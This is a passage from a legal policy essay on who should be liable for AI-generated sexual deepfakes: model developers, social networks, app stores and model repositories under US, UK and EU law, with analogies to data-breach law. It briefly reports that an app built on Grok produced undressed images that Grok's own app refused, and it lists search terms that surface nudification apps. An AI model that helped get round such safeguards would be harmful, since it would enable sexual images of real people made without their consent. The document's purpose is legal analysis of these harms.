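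The adapter's author is also a marginal case. A hobbyist who uploads a file for free is probably exempt, but one who makes adapters for paid bounties looks commercial. The app's operator cannot argue that it is non-commercial, since it charges for every picture. The directive would treat it as the manufacturer of the finished product and hold it liable for any defects in the free files it used.

The exclusion covers only claims under the directive. National negligence law still applies, and the AI Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't extend to practices that the Act prohibits. The new ban on systems without reasonable measures against sexual deepfakes could therefore apply to a free release. But the AI Act distinguishes a model from a system, which also has parts such as a user interface. A company that publishes only weights may argue that it hasn't put a system on the market.

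## Hosting platforms: immunity, notice and removal duties

The two remaining parties in the invented case are the repository that hosted the adapter and the social network where the boy posted the picture. If the operator had sold its app through Apple or Google, there would be an app store too. None of them set out to make the picture, but they are easy to find and can afford to pay. In the United States, anyone who sues them must first overcome Section 230 as a defense.

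### What Section 230 protects

Section 230, enacted in 1996, protects providers and users of an "interactive computer service" from claims that treat them as the publisher or speaker of information somebody else provided. The term covers almost any website or app. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) adds that companies remain liable for information they developed themselves and for activities unrelated to other people's content.

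The social network meets all three conditions if the girl sues it over the boy's post. It runs a website, she objects to it publishing the picture, and the boy supplied the picture. Warning the network first would not normally help her. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a prankster had posted advertisements, with a stranger's phone number, for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected America Online even after the stranger had complained repeatedly about the posts.

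She would do better with a claim about something other than publishing. In *Doe v. Twitter* (2025), two boys sued over a sexual video of them that Twitter had at first refused to take down. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred most of their claims but let two continue. The first was that Twitter had been too slow to report the video to the national clearinghouse for missing and exploited children, which federal law requires platforms to do once they become aware of CSAM. An adult could not bring that claim. The second was that Twitter had designed its reporting tool so badly that victims struggled to use it.

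The company behind a hosted generator has more trouble meeting the third condition. The statute treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as its provider, so one picture can have two providers. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a website loses protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The site had required people looking for a room to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and sorted them by their answers. In the girl's case, the photograph that the boy uploaded was lawful, and the company's model generated the naked body that makes the result unlawful.

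### Whether a generated picture is the user's content

The company would reply that the boy asked for the naked body. On this view, the model is a neutral tool that follows instructions, and the picture is his as much as if he had painted it in an editing program. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* argues that Section 230 extends to generative AI, relying partly on *Taamneh*, where the Supreme Court treated Twitter's recommendation algorithm as indifferent to the content it passed on. *Taamneh* is weak support because the algorithm recommended posts that users had already finished, and the Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

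Jess Miers, a law professor, makes a more practical argument in Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026). She thinks it is hard to justify holding a company liable if a user deliberately got around its reasonable safeguards. Her argument supports a negligence standard, but it doesn't settle who created the picture. The same article quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who suggests that courts may treat the user and the model as "some kind of co-creators". Given the words "in part", being a co-creator with the boy would not obviously help the company.

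Most of the other evidence also suggests that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch remarked, without ruling on the point, that AI can produce content that goes beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting" what others have written, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*. Fortune (2025) quotes an observer of the *Garcia* case who noticed that Character.AI had tried several defences but never Section 230. Even supporters of immunity seem unsure that it already exists. *Generative AI Is the Next Challenge for Section 230* (2023), from the technology think tank ITIF, urged Congress to expand the statute to cover generated content, which would be unnecessary if the statute clearly covered it already. In the same year, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to exclude generative AI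 from Section 230. Congress has passed neither change.

The closest American ruling so far is in *Bouck v. Meta*, where victims of investment scams sued over advertisements on Facebook. In March 2026 the judge rejected Meta's Section 230 defence because Meta's generative AI had allegedly contributed to the wording of the ads. The surviving claims included negligence and aiding fraud (Tushnet, 2026, *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*). According to Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, the court dismissed the case in June because federal securities law overrode the claims. Goldman contrasts *Bouck* with *Suddeth*, another case against Facebook, where Section 230 barred claims about how its algorithms amplified content.

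*Bouck* supports the girl's case because an image generator contributes far more to a nude picture than Meta's tool contributed to an advertiser's text. But *Bouck* is one trial judge's ruling on unproven allegations. In July a Delaware judge also let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google over false accusations generated by its chatbot Bard, though Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes a decision based on ordinary defamation law and mentions no Section 230 defence. A court in Munich reached a similar conclusion without the statute. According to a post in Techdirt's *liability* series, it held Google directly responsible for false statements in its AI search summaries because it regarded them as Google's own content.

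On 10 August 2026, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that Section 230 is a defence to liability and not an immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick, writing in Techdirt's *section 230* series, thinks this removes the most valuable part of the statute, which let hosts get weak cases dismissed before they became expensive. Unlike a large network, a volunteer-run model archive probably can't afford a longer case, and may settle or delete files instead.

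### Liability after notice

A legislature can choose notice-based liability, which falls between immunity and ordinary negligence. Under this rule, a host pays only if it knew about a specific piece of content, usually because somebody reported it, and failed to remove it in time. A victim doesn't have to prove that the host wanted the content there, and she can use her own report to prove that the host knew about it. The host doesn't have to search for abuse that nobody has reported, though it might have to under negligence.

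Since 1998, American copyright law has generally let a host keep its safe harbour if it promptly removes a pirated film after the owner complains. The uploader can object and get the file restored, and anyone who knowingly lies in a complaint can owe damages.

The judges in *Zeran* thought such a rule would be dangerous for other kinds of content. A host can't investigate every complaint, so it would remove whatever people complained about, and anyone who disliked a post could have it taken down. The usual answer is that intimate images are a special case, because they rarely contribute to public debate and a host can generally recognize one at a glance, although it can't tell from the image whether the person in it consented.

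### Social networks and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Congress passed in 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent. Its third section requires "covered platforms", mainly sites and apps that provide a forum for users' content, to remove such images after notice. Email providers are exempt. The removal duty took effect on 19 May 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces it.

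The girl, or a parent acting for her, would start with the request form that the Act requires the network to display clearly. A valid request has four parts: a signature, enough information to locate the picture, a short statement that she believes in good faith it was published without her consent, and contact details. She doesn't have to prove that the picture is fake, because the Act covers both real photographs and realistic forgeries.

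The network then has 48 hours to remove the picture and must also make reasonable efforts to remove any identical copies it knows about. Networks can find copies with perceptual hashes, compact fingerprints that match pictures that look alike, but the duty covers only identical copies. A classmate who crops the picture or adds a caption has arguably made a different one, so the victim may have to report each variant.

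If the network misses the deadline, she can report it to the FTC, which can seek a penalty of up to $53,088 for each violation. The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) advises platforms to number each request so that victims can track it. The Act doesn't let her sue the network, and she would receive none of the penalty. Prompt removal wouldn't have spared her much either, because half the school saw the picture before anyone reported it.

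So far the FTC has mostly sent letters. Before the deadline it reminded companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X of their duties, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). It then warned 12 companies that offer AI image-manipulation tools, according to GRC Report's *FTC Escalates Take It Down Enforcement With New Warnings*. In its template letter to nudification services, the FTC complains that they have no removal process, but adds that its staff have not formally determined that anyone broke the law. In late September the FTC was still inviting complaints through *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), and it does not appear to have sued a platform yet. Criminal enforcement has moved faster. Cole (2026), in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reports a 15-year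 sentence for James Strahler, whose crimes involved threats of violence as well as real and generated images.

The warnings to nudification services may be hard to enforce, because such a service often has no public post for the victim to report. The Act does cover businesses that regularly "make available" non-consensual intimate images, and the FTC could argue that selling an image to a customer counts as making it available. Even then, a removal duty would have little effect, because the business can produce the same picture again in seconds.

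Before the Act passed, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that people would use it to remove lawful material. Unlike copyright law, the Act gives the uploader no right to have a picture restored and has no specific penalty for a false request. It also protects a platform that removes a lawful picture in good faith. President Trump added to this concern in March 2025, when he told Congress that he would use the law himself and claimed that nobody was treated worse online.

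The incentives support the objection. Suppose a network thinks a request has only a 10% chance of being valid, and expects the FTC to penalise it for one in every hundred valid requests it ignores. Refusing the request carries an expected penalty of about $53, while a typical post earns the network a few cents. The network will therefore remove the picture with little review. It could remove a journalist's photograph of a protest with some nudity this way, or an adult performer's own work.

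This is a reason to amend the Act rather than abandon it. It makes sense to remove a picture before hearing the dispute, because a platform can restore a lawful picture after a few days, but nobody can recall an intimate one once people have saved it. But the uploader should then be able to object. Congress could copy that right from copyright law, require the picture to stay offline until somebody has decided the objection, and penalise people who knowingly lie in a removal request.

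### App stores

The removal duty covers intimate pictures, so it doesn't reach the apps themselves. In July 2026 San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, instead sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps in their stores. The letters are demands, not court orders, although Tate (2026) reports them under the headline *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*. They could still start the 30-day period in California's AB 621. If the letters contained evidence about the apps, and a court decided that listing an app is one of the services the law covers, the stores could no longer claim that they didn't know about those 13.

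The public evidence against the app stores comes mainly from the Tech Transparency Project, a research group that investigates large technology companies. In January 2026 it found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 on Apple's App Store that could easily make sexualised pictures of women without their consent (Campaign for Accountability, *TTP Report*, 2026). Google and Apple each removed more than two dozen apps after the group and CNBC contacted them.

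In April, the Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* examined whether the stores were leading people to these apps. The researchers set up new accounts on an iPhone and an Android phone and searched each store for seven terms: "nudify", "undress", "deepfake", "deepnude", "adult AI", "face swap" and "AI NSFW". They downloaded the first ten results for each search, including any advertisements, and used the apps' free features to try to undress AI-generated pictures of women.

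| | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Different apps in the results | 46 | 49 |
| Apps that could undress women | 18 (39%) | 20 (41%) |
| Apps removed by the store after the findings | 15 | 7 |

In three of the Apple searches, the first result was an advertisement for such an app, and Apple sells and places those advertisements itself. Both stores also suggested search terms that led to more of these apps. This could matter legally, because a store that sells an advertisement or suggests a search term does more than carry a developer's listing. Thirty-one of the apps had age ratings that allowed minors to use them.

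Some of the companies dispute the findings. Google said that an outside body, the International Age Rating Coalition, sets the age ratings. A lawyer for the face-swap app Reface said that Google had investigated the app after the January report and found it fully compliant. Kindroid, an AI companion app that had produced a picture of a woman in a bikini, replied that swimwear isn't sexual content. The definition affects the results, because the group counted apps that left women "scantily clad". It also counted some apps based on their templates, without running them, because they had no free features.

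The group's totals of 483 million downloads and $122 million in revenue also need care, because they include people who used these apps for harmless purposes. Sherman (2026), a campaigner, gives a much larger figure in the opinion piece *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, saying the two companies made $3.9 billion from nudification apps. That sum includes revenue from Grok, which people pay for mainly as a chatbot. None of these figures affects the core finding that several apps produced fully topless pictures from a short prompt and were among the first search results for "undress".

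Safeguards in one company's app can also be missing from another company's app that runs on the same model. In one test, Grok's own app refused to undress women, but Uncensored AI, an app that ran on Grok, did it on request. Uncensored AI's developer said he had not known that Grok could produce such content, and he tightened his settings.

Victims who sue an app store will have to deal with a September 2026 ruling in which a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action by people who had lost money to fraudulent cryptocurrency apps on Google Play. As Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports, the plaintiffs alleged that Google had falsely advertised the store as safe. Plaintiffs often frame a claim this way to avoid Section 230, because a company's promises are its own words, but the judge held that the statute barred the claim anyway.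 The judge allowed the plaintiffs to rewrite the complaint, so the case may continue.

Other courts have been less generous to app stores. In *United States v. EZ Lynk* (2025), the government sued a company whose system let drivers download software that disabled their emissions controls. Goldman calls the system "a type of app store" in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*. A federal appeals court refused to apply Section 230 at that stage of the case because the company had allegedly worked with the software's creators. The same year, a California judge let people who had lost money on casino-style apps sue Apple and Google for processing the payments, reasoning that taking payments isn't publishing. A victim of a nudification app could try the same argument, since the stores usually take a share of subscriptions.

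A negligence standard would be easier to apply to app stores than to other hosts, because the stores already review apps before listing them. A reviewer could upload a generated picture of a clothed woman and ask the app to undress her, as the researchers did. Developers can defeat a single test by switching the function on after approval. Sherman cites a *Wired* investigation that found more than 400 apps that could produce deepfakes. In October 2026 Apple changed its guidelines to ban nudification apps that pose as ordinary photo editors. Its rules arguably banned them already, so the change will matter only if Apple retests apps already on sale.

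### Model repositories

Person-specific adapters create a different problem for hosts, because the files contain no pictures to inspect. Many of the celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues counted on Civitai had no sexual label. An adapter trained on an actress's red-carpet photographs may contain nothing intimate, but a user can combine it with another file to produce pornography of her.

Whether the law should treat hosting such a file like hosting an image depends partly on what the file contains. Mai and colleagues note that British and American guidance treats data that people can convert into an illegal image as the image itself, so that nobody can escape the law by storing it in a zip file. Unlike a zip file that holds a particular picture, a model's parameters describe how to draw an endless number of new ones, and people can rarely recover a specific training image from them.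 Hosting an adapter is therefore more like stocking a tool than displaying a picture.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers the sample images on an adapter's page but probably not the adapter itself, so the actress could have the samples removed while the adapter stayed up. Section 230 probably protects the repository too, since the uploader supplied the file. That protection is weaker if the site also runs the models for its users, as Civitai does. Civitai is a hosted generator for the pictures made that way, and it faces the same argument as xAI about who created them.

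Even a willing repository would find requests hard to check. The obvious way to check whether an adapter reproduces a particular woman is to run it, which could create new intimate pictures of her. Mai and colleagues describe a program that instead feeds random noise through the model and adapter and classifies the adapter from the resulting internal signals, without generating any images. Researchers have used this method to detect adapters specialised for CSAM, but nobody has yet built a version that reliably recognises a particular woman's face.

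Simple bans avoid the need for such tests. In May 2025, just after its card processor withdrew, Civitai banned all models and images of real people, sexual or not. It said that payment companies required the change and also cited new laws, including the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The ban probably removed some harmless parodies, but moderators can enforce it by checking whether a model depicts a real person, without predicting how people will use it.

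The news site 404 Media reported in July 2025 that users had copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. That company's policy forbids sexual content made without the consent of the people in it, but an adapter for a face isn't sexual until someone uses it to make sexual content. Communities had moved in a similar way. Ding and colleagues recount that when Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in 2018, many members went to MrDeepFakes, which became a hub for deepfake pictures and technical advice. A notice rule that applied to every large repository would leave users fewer places to post such models, but it would not cover files they share privately.

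### British and European duties

The UK's Online Safety Act requires social networks and search services to take proportionate measures, without waiting for complaints, to stop users encountering the most serious illegal content, including CSAM and NCII. They must also remove such content once they are aware of it. Because the measures only have to be proportionate, the duty is much like negligence, except that a regulator, Ofcom, decides what is reasonable instead of a jury. Ofcom can fine a company the greater of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue. Even a proportionate duty can drive out a small host. Civitai blocked British users in July 2025, saying it could not afford to comply.

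The EU's Digital Services Act keeps notice-based liability as its main rule. A host is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about if it acts quickly once it does, and a sufficiently precise report counts as knowledge. Governments can't require hosts to monitor everything. The EU Act handles wrongful removals better than the American one. A host must give the uploader reasons. Larger platforms must also offer a way to appeal, and they must suspend people who keep sending plainly unfounded reports. The very largest platforms also have to assess and reduce systemic risks.

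European data protection law may now require hosts to do more than remove material after notice. In *Russmedia* (2025), an advertisement posted on a Romanian website falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. The website's operator removed it within an hour of her complaint, which would satisfy almost any notice rule, but other sites had already copied it. The EU's highest court held that the operator should have checked before publication whether the advertiser was the woman or had her consent, and could not rely on the protection for hosts. The case concerned a marketplace for advertisements, but if courts apply the same reasoning to social networks, those networks will have to screen sensitive posts in advance.

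### What strict liability would do to a host

Strict liability would also encourage hosts to screen uploads, and they can screen too much. Suppose a network carries 10 million uploads a month, and 50 of them are non-consensual intimate images. Each would do $20,000 of harm, for a total of $1 million. The network earns 6 cents an upload, or $600,000 a month, and its users gain another 50 cents an upload that they don't pay for.

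The network can spend $100,000 a month on a filter that checks every upload. On a moderate setting, the filter stops 80% of the abusive images and wrongly blocks 50,000 lawful posts. On an aggressive setting, it stops 95% but wrongly blocks 500,000. Suppose that handling reports instead costs $20,000 and prevents 30% of the harm, because victims miss some images and find others too late.

| Rule | What the network does | Harm left | Network's profit | Value to society |
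|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Nothing | $1,000,000 | $600,000 | $4.60 million |
| Notice | Removes reported images | $700,000 | $580,000 | $4.88 million |
| Negligence | Moderate filter | $200,000 | $497,000 | $5.27 million |
| Strict liability | Aggressive filter | $50,000 | $420,000 | $5.17 million |

Under strict liability, the network prefers the aggressive setting because it reduces damages by a further $150,000 and costs only $27,000 in lost income. Its users lose another $225,000, which the network ignores. The general tool had the same problem, but the network can protect itself by blocking other people's lawful posts instead of closing. Negligence gives the best result, but only if the court counts the wrongly blocked posts as part of the burden. A court that looked only at the network's own costs would require the aggressive filter too.

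The ranking depends on how well a service can filter. An encrypted messaging service can't read what its users send, so under strict liability it would owe the full $1 million and lose $400,000 a month. It would have to close or give up encryption, even though its value to society is $4.6 million. A notice rule is probably the most that such a service can meet, since recipients can still report pictures. A model repository is in between, because it can ban adapters of real people but can't tell which general-purpose files will end up in an undressing app. If it had to pay for the harm done with all of them, it would probably stop accepting uploads from strangers.

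App stores could bear strict liability more easily than social networks. They carry far fewer apps than a network carries posts, know which developers they pay and can make those developers contribute to the cost of testing or insurance. Some of that cost would fall on developers of harmless photo editors, and it would burden small developers most. But a store could test each editor before blocking it, which a network can't do with 10 million pictures.

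## What data-breach law shows about liability for a stranger's crime

Companies that store personal data face claims much like those against the makers and hosts of image tools. A thief gets past weak security, nobody can find him, and the people whose data he took sue the company. American courts and legislatures have dealt with these cases for about twenty years and have already tried several of the rules people now propose for image tools.

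### The duty of reasonable security

Hackers broke into the computer systems of the hotel company Wyndham three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, they took the card details of more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. The FTC sued Wyndham under a federal statute that prohibits unfair business practices. It alleged that hotels kept card numbers in readable text and that critical points in the network had no firewall. At one hotel, the username and password for remote access were both "micros", the name of the system's developer.

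In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a company can be liable for harm it could foresee even if somebody else caused the harm more directly. The court rejected Wyndham's argument that a business doesn't treat its customers unfairly when criminals attack the business itself. The judges could think of no authority for that argument.

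Wyndham also complained that nobody had told it which precautions the law required. The court answered that the statute requires a comparison of costs and benefits, much like the Hand formula. It accepted that some cases would be borderline, but Wyndham allegedly had no firewall where it needed one and had been hacked three times. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2015) quotes the FTC's summary, under which reasonable security depends on how sensitive the data is, how much the company holds, how large and complex the business is, and what the available tools cost. The ruling only allowed the FTC's case to continue, and Wyndham settled later that year.

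The company behind a hosted generator could make both of Wyndham's arguments, but they would be weak once it knew that users were undressing people in photos. A generator with no nudity filter resembles a network with no firewall. If the company had a good filter and a user got past it, the FTC would have a much harder case. The statute protects "consumers", and the girl in the invented case is not the company's customer, but the FTC has not limited itself to protecting customers. In 2015 it used the same power against a man who posted nude photographs of women on his website without their consent.

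An FTC case may bring victims no money, so they usually sue for negligence. In Pennsylvania, thieves stole the bank details and social security numbers of all 62,000 current and former employees of a medical centre, UPMC, and used the data to file false tax returns. The lower courts refused to recognise any duty. They feared hundreds of thousands of lawsuits, which could put some organisations out of business. They also thought judges had no accepted standard of care to apply and that better security would not prevent every breach.

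The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018) reversed the lower courts. UPMC had required its employees to hand over personal data and stored it on computers connected to the internet, allegedly without adequate protection. The court held that this created a risk and therefore a duty to take reasonable care. The thieves' crime didn't remove the duty, because theft was the danger that security should have guarded against. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2019) describes the decision as the first in which a state supreme court formally recognised such a duty.

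*Dittman* would help the girl against a hosted generator, which receives her photograph. It also helps answer the objection that no filter is perfect, because a dissenting judge in the lower appeals court pointed out that a duty doesn't have to prevent all harm to be worth imposing. The decision is less useful against the developer of an open-weight model. Publishing the weights is an act and may create a risk, but UPMC had collected data from the people who were later harmed.

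### Who counts as injured

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which requires a concrete injury. The Supreme Court made such an injury harder to show in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a case about inaccurate rather than stolen data. The credit agency TransUnion had compared only first and last names before marking people's files with a warning that they might be on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. According to the opinion on FindLaw, 8,185 people sued as a class, and a jury awarded each of them $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages. An appeals court cut the total from more than $60 million to about $40 million.

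The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to other businesses could claim damages over the warnings. The others had suffered no concrete harm from a false statement that stayed in TransUnion's own files. The risk that somebody might see it later could support a court order to prevent the harm, but not damages.

Lower courts have since had to apply this to stolen data. In *Holmes v. Elephant Insurance* (2025), hackers had taken nearly 3 million driver's licence numbers from an insurer. Two of the four plaintiffs had found their numbers posted on the dark web, and a federal appeals court let only those two sue. It compared their injury to the tort of publicly disclosing private information. Inside Class Actions' *Standing in the Dark* (2025) quotes its test, which covers information that a person "would justifiably prefer to tightly control". According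 to Parker Poe (2025), the court did not accept possession by hackers, a higher risk of identity theft, or distress about that risk as enough.

Lawfare notes that the court broke with other appeals courts by allowing claims over information that isn't embarrassing. The insurer asked the Supreme Court to decide whether it mattered that thieves, not the company, had published the numbers. Mealey's *High Court Dismisses Cert Petition Seeking Review Of Data Breach Standing Decision* (2026) reports that the parties settled before the Court could answer.

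A generator's lawyers would probably raise the same point, because it was the boy who posted the picture. Otherwise the girl should have little trouble showing standing, since half her school saw the picture and a nude picture is private under any test. Standing is more doubtful for a girl whose classmate makes a picture and keeps it on his phone. She could argue that making it was itself an intrusion on her privacy, a kind of injury the Supreme Court lists as traditional. An actress who finds an adapter of her face in a repository, but no sexual picture made with it, is closer to the 6,332 people who lost in *TransUnion*. She might get an order to remove the file but no damages. State courts apply their own rules on standing, so plaintiffs like these may do better there.

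### A fixed sum for each person

If a business fails to maintain reasonable security and somebody steals California residents' data, each resident can claim $100 to $750 per incident, or their actual loss if that is greater, under the statute as FindLaw publishes it. The state's privacy regulator adjusts the range for inflation, and since January 2025 it has been $107 to $799. A plaintiff has to prove that the security was inadequate, so this is a negligence rule that removes only the need to prove the amount of loss.

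Suppose a court held a small open developer with $2 million in assets liable to 10,000 people after users of its model made sexual pictures of them. The table uses the two ends of California's original range and $150,000, the basic sum in the DEFIANCE Act. It leaves out legal fees.

| Sum per person | Total owed | Effect on the developer | What each victim could collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $1 million | Loses half its assets | $100 |
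| $750 | $7.5 million | Bankrupt | About $200 |
| $150,000 | $1.5 billion | Bankrupt | About $200 |

Victims would collect no more at $150,000 a person than at $750, because either sum would take everything the developer has. The higher sum wouldn't make this developer more careful either. Suppose a $150,000 safeguard would cut its chance of losing such a case from 20% to 10%. At $100 a person, the safeguard would save the developer an expected $100,000, less than it costs. At $750 a person, it would save about $200,000, so it would be worth buying. At $150,000 a person, it would save the same $200,000, because the developer can't lose more than it has. A company that could pay the full $1.5 billion would save an expected $150 million.

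The threat of bankruptcy might still stop the developer from releasing anything. A university group or a volunteer earns little from a release and may decide that even a 1% chance of ruin is too much.

The right sum depends on how much harm each picture does and how often victims sue successfully. In the earlier example of the social network, each image did $20,000 of harm, so $750 would cover less than 4% of it. A sum of $150,000 would be seven and a half times the harm, which makes sense as a deterrent only if about one victim in seven or eight collects. It would be far too much in a class action that includes all 10,000 victims.

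Courts and legislatures have started to limit such totals. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), a jury's findings about unlawful marketing calls produced an award of $925 million, at $500 a call. A federal appeals court told the trial judge to consider whether a total that large was constitutional. Under Illinois's law on fingerprints and other biometric data, the restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion if every scan of an employee's finger counted separately. In 2024 the Illinois legislature limited each person to one recovery. The choice between counting each act and counting each person also matters for image tools, because one user can make hundreds of pictures of the same woman in an evening.

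When setting the award, a California court can also consider factors including the seriousness of the misconduct and the defendant's assets and net worth, according to Justia's *2021 California Code* (2021). Under a similar rule for images, a court could set a high sum for a profitable nudification service and a low one for a student.

### A defence for companies that follow a standard

Ohio Revised Code's *Chapter 1354* gives companies that adopt a recognised security standard a complete defence to tort claims that blame a data breach on unreasonable security. To qualify under the code's *Safe harbor requirements* (2018), a company must write and comply with a cybersecurity programme that reasonably conforms to an industry framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. How much the company must do depends on its size, its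 resources and the sensitivity of its data. The company has to prove that it qualifies, and the defence doesn't cover claims for breach of contract.

A fixed list of precautions goes out of date, which is a weakness of the safe harbour that Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues propose for image generators. Ohio's design addresses this problem. When the body behind a security framework revises it, companies generally have a year to comply with the new version. The legislature therefore doesn't need expertise in network security, and companies can't rely indefinitely on precautions that were normal in 2018.

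Image tools don't yet have a suitable framework. Thorn's Safety by Design principles cover only children. A 2024 NIST report surveys ways to prevent sexual images of adults and children, but it doesn't set requirements for developers to meet. Somebody would have to write a standard specifying, for instance, how often a filter may fail and how many steps of fine-tuning a safeguard should withstand. The large developers would probably dominate the drafting, since they employ most of the people who know how to test this. They might choose precautions that they already take and that small competitors can't afford.

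A complete defence also leaves the victim with nothing when a compliant company's safeguards fail. Connecticut's weaker version protects compliant companies only from punitive damages, and Texas adopted a similar rule in 2025 for businesses with fewer than 250 employees. Under such a rule, the girl could still claim compensation from a careless company that had followed the standard on paper, and a small developer would know that its liability was limited to the harm it did.

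### Making the company prove its care

In an ordinary negligence case, the girl has to prove that the company's safeguards were inadequate, although the company has all the test results. European data protection law puts this burden on the company. Under Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can claim compensation for damage, including distress, caused by a breach of the regulation. A company avoids liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

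The EU's highest court explained how this works after a hacking attack on Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency. In July 2019 the media reported that personal data about millions of people had appeared online, according to the court's press release, CJEU's *Cybercrime* (2023). A woman identified as VB sued the agency because she feared someone would misuse her data. Like Wyndham, the agency had itself been the target of a crime.

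According to European Law Blog (2024), the court held that the attack did not by itself prove that the agency's security was inadequate, so liability is not strict. But the attack did not excuse the agency, which had to prove that its measures were appropriate. If they were not, it could still avoid liability by proving that its failure had not caused the damage. VB's fear could count as damage if it was well-founded, according to *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024). The Advocate General, who advises the court, had described the rule as liability for "presumed fault" in an opinion summarised in SCL's *Advocate General says that unlawful access to personal data by third parties* (2023).

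Presumed fault would make a large difference for a hosted generator. The girl may struggle to show that a reasonable filter would have stopped a boy who kept trying. Under this rule, the company would have to show that the filter wouldn't have stopped him. It would also have to explain why it hadn't run tests, so it would gain nothing by avoiding them. A small developer could struggle to satisfy the rule even if it had been careful, because it may not have kept the records. A short standard like Ohio's would make presumed fault more suitable for such developers by telling them what to document.

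In Europe the girl may be able to use Article 82 of the GDPR directly. It covers any breach of the regulation, and a hosted generator that turns her photograph into a nude picture processes her personal data, probably without a lawful reason. The company may answer that it only followed the boy's instructions. She would find it harder to claim against the developer of an open-weight model, because the developer never received the photograph. Awards may also be small. In 2024 Germany's highest civil court suggested that about €100 could be enough for people who had merely lost control of data copied from Facebook. A sexual picture is far more serious, but no fixed minimum applies.

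### Citron's argument for strict liability

The law professor Danielle Citron argued in *Reservoirs of Danger* (2007) that companies should pay for data breaches however careful they had been. She compared personal data to the water in the reservoirs that powered nineteenth-century textile mills, since both are harmless until they escape. In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst into a neighbour's mine. The owner had hired competent contractors and was not careless himself, but the English courts made him pay because he had brought something onto his land that was likely to do damage if it escaped.

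She gave several reasons to prefer this rule to negligence. Security technology changes so quickly that nobody can be sure what reasonable care requires. Even careful companies suffer breaches, and under negligence their victims bear the loss. A company that had to pay for every leak would also think harder about which data to keep, which is Shavell's point about activity levels. The Shostack + Friends Blog's *Reservoirs of Data* (2006), written by security specialists, found her argument strong when a draft appeared.

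The history of *Rylands* only partly supports Citron. The judges decided the case in the aftermath of the Dale Dyke disaster of 1864, in which a burst reservoir killed 238 people. Later English courts narrowed the rule, and UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) concludes that liability under it "is not that strict", since the kind of damage has to be foreseeable. The courts also made an exception for the acts of strangers. In *Rickards v. Lothian* (1913), somebody deliberately blocked a washbasin and left the tap running, which flooded the floor below. The court held that the occupier was not liable for a stranger's malicious act that he could not reasonably have prevented. Defendants could raise the same defence in most cases involving data breaches or sexual deepfakes.

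American courts have stayed with negligence in breach cases, partly for practical reasons. The *Dittman* employees asked only for reasonable care, and the court could require that by applying an old duty to new facts. Strict liability would have needed a new rule, and the lower courts had thought that even negligence might ruin some organisations. The existing strict liability rule for abnormally dangerous activities did not fit, because almost every employer stores personal data and the losses are mostly financial.

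Citron's argument about activity levels applies best to nudification services, which society would like fewer of. Her point about uncertain standards fits open-weight models, because researchers still disagree about which safeguards last. But uncertainty would also make it hard for the developer of an open-weight model to estimate what it would owe under strict liability. A data holder can reduce its risk by deleting old records and still stay in business, whereas the developer can't delete copies of a model that other people have downloaded.

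### Whether the rules reduce harm

The best-known evidence on deterrence concerns disclosure laws, which require companies to tell people when somebody has stolen their data. States adopted these laws at different times, starting with California in 2003. So in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) compared identity theft complaints to the FTC between 2002 and 2009 in states that had adopted a law and states that had not yet adopted one. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average.

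That effect is modest and may be fragile. iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?* reported that an earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect, even after allowing for income, urbanisation and the strictness of each law. The figures also come from people who chose to complain, so the study would understate the benefit if warning letters prompt more victims to report identity theft.

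In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari argues that treating breach notification laws as all the same hides important differences. Some require companies to tell a regulator or the credit agencies as well as the victims, and some let victims sue. Kesari uses synthetic control, which compares each state that adopted a law with a weighted mix of other states whose identity theft rates had previously followed a similar path. This makes it less likely that a national trend will be mistaken for the effect of a law.

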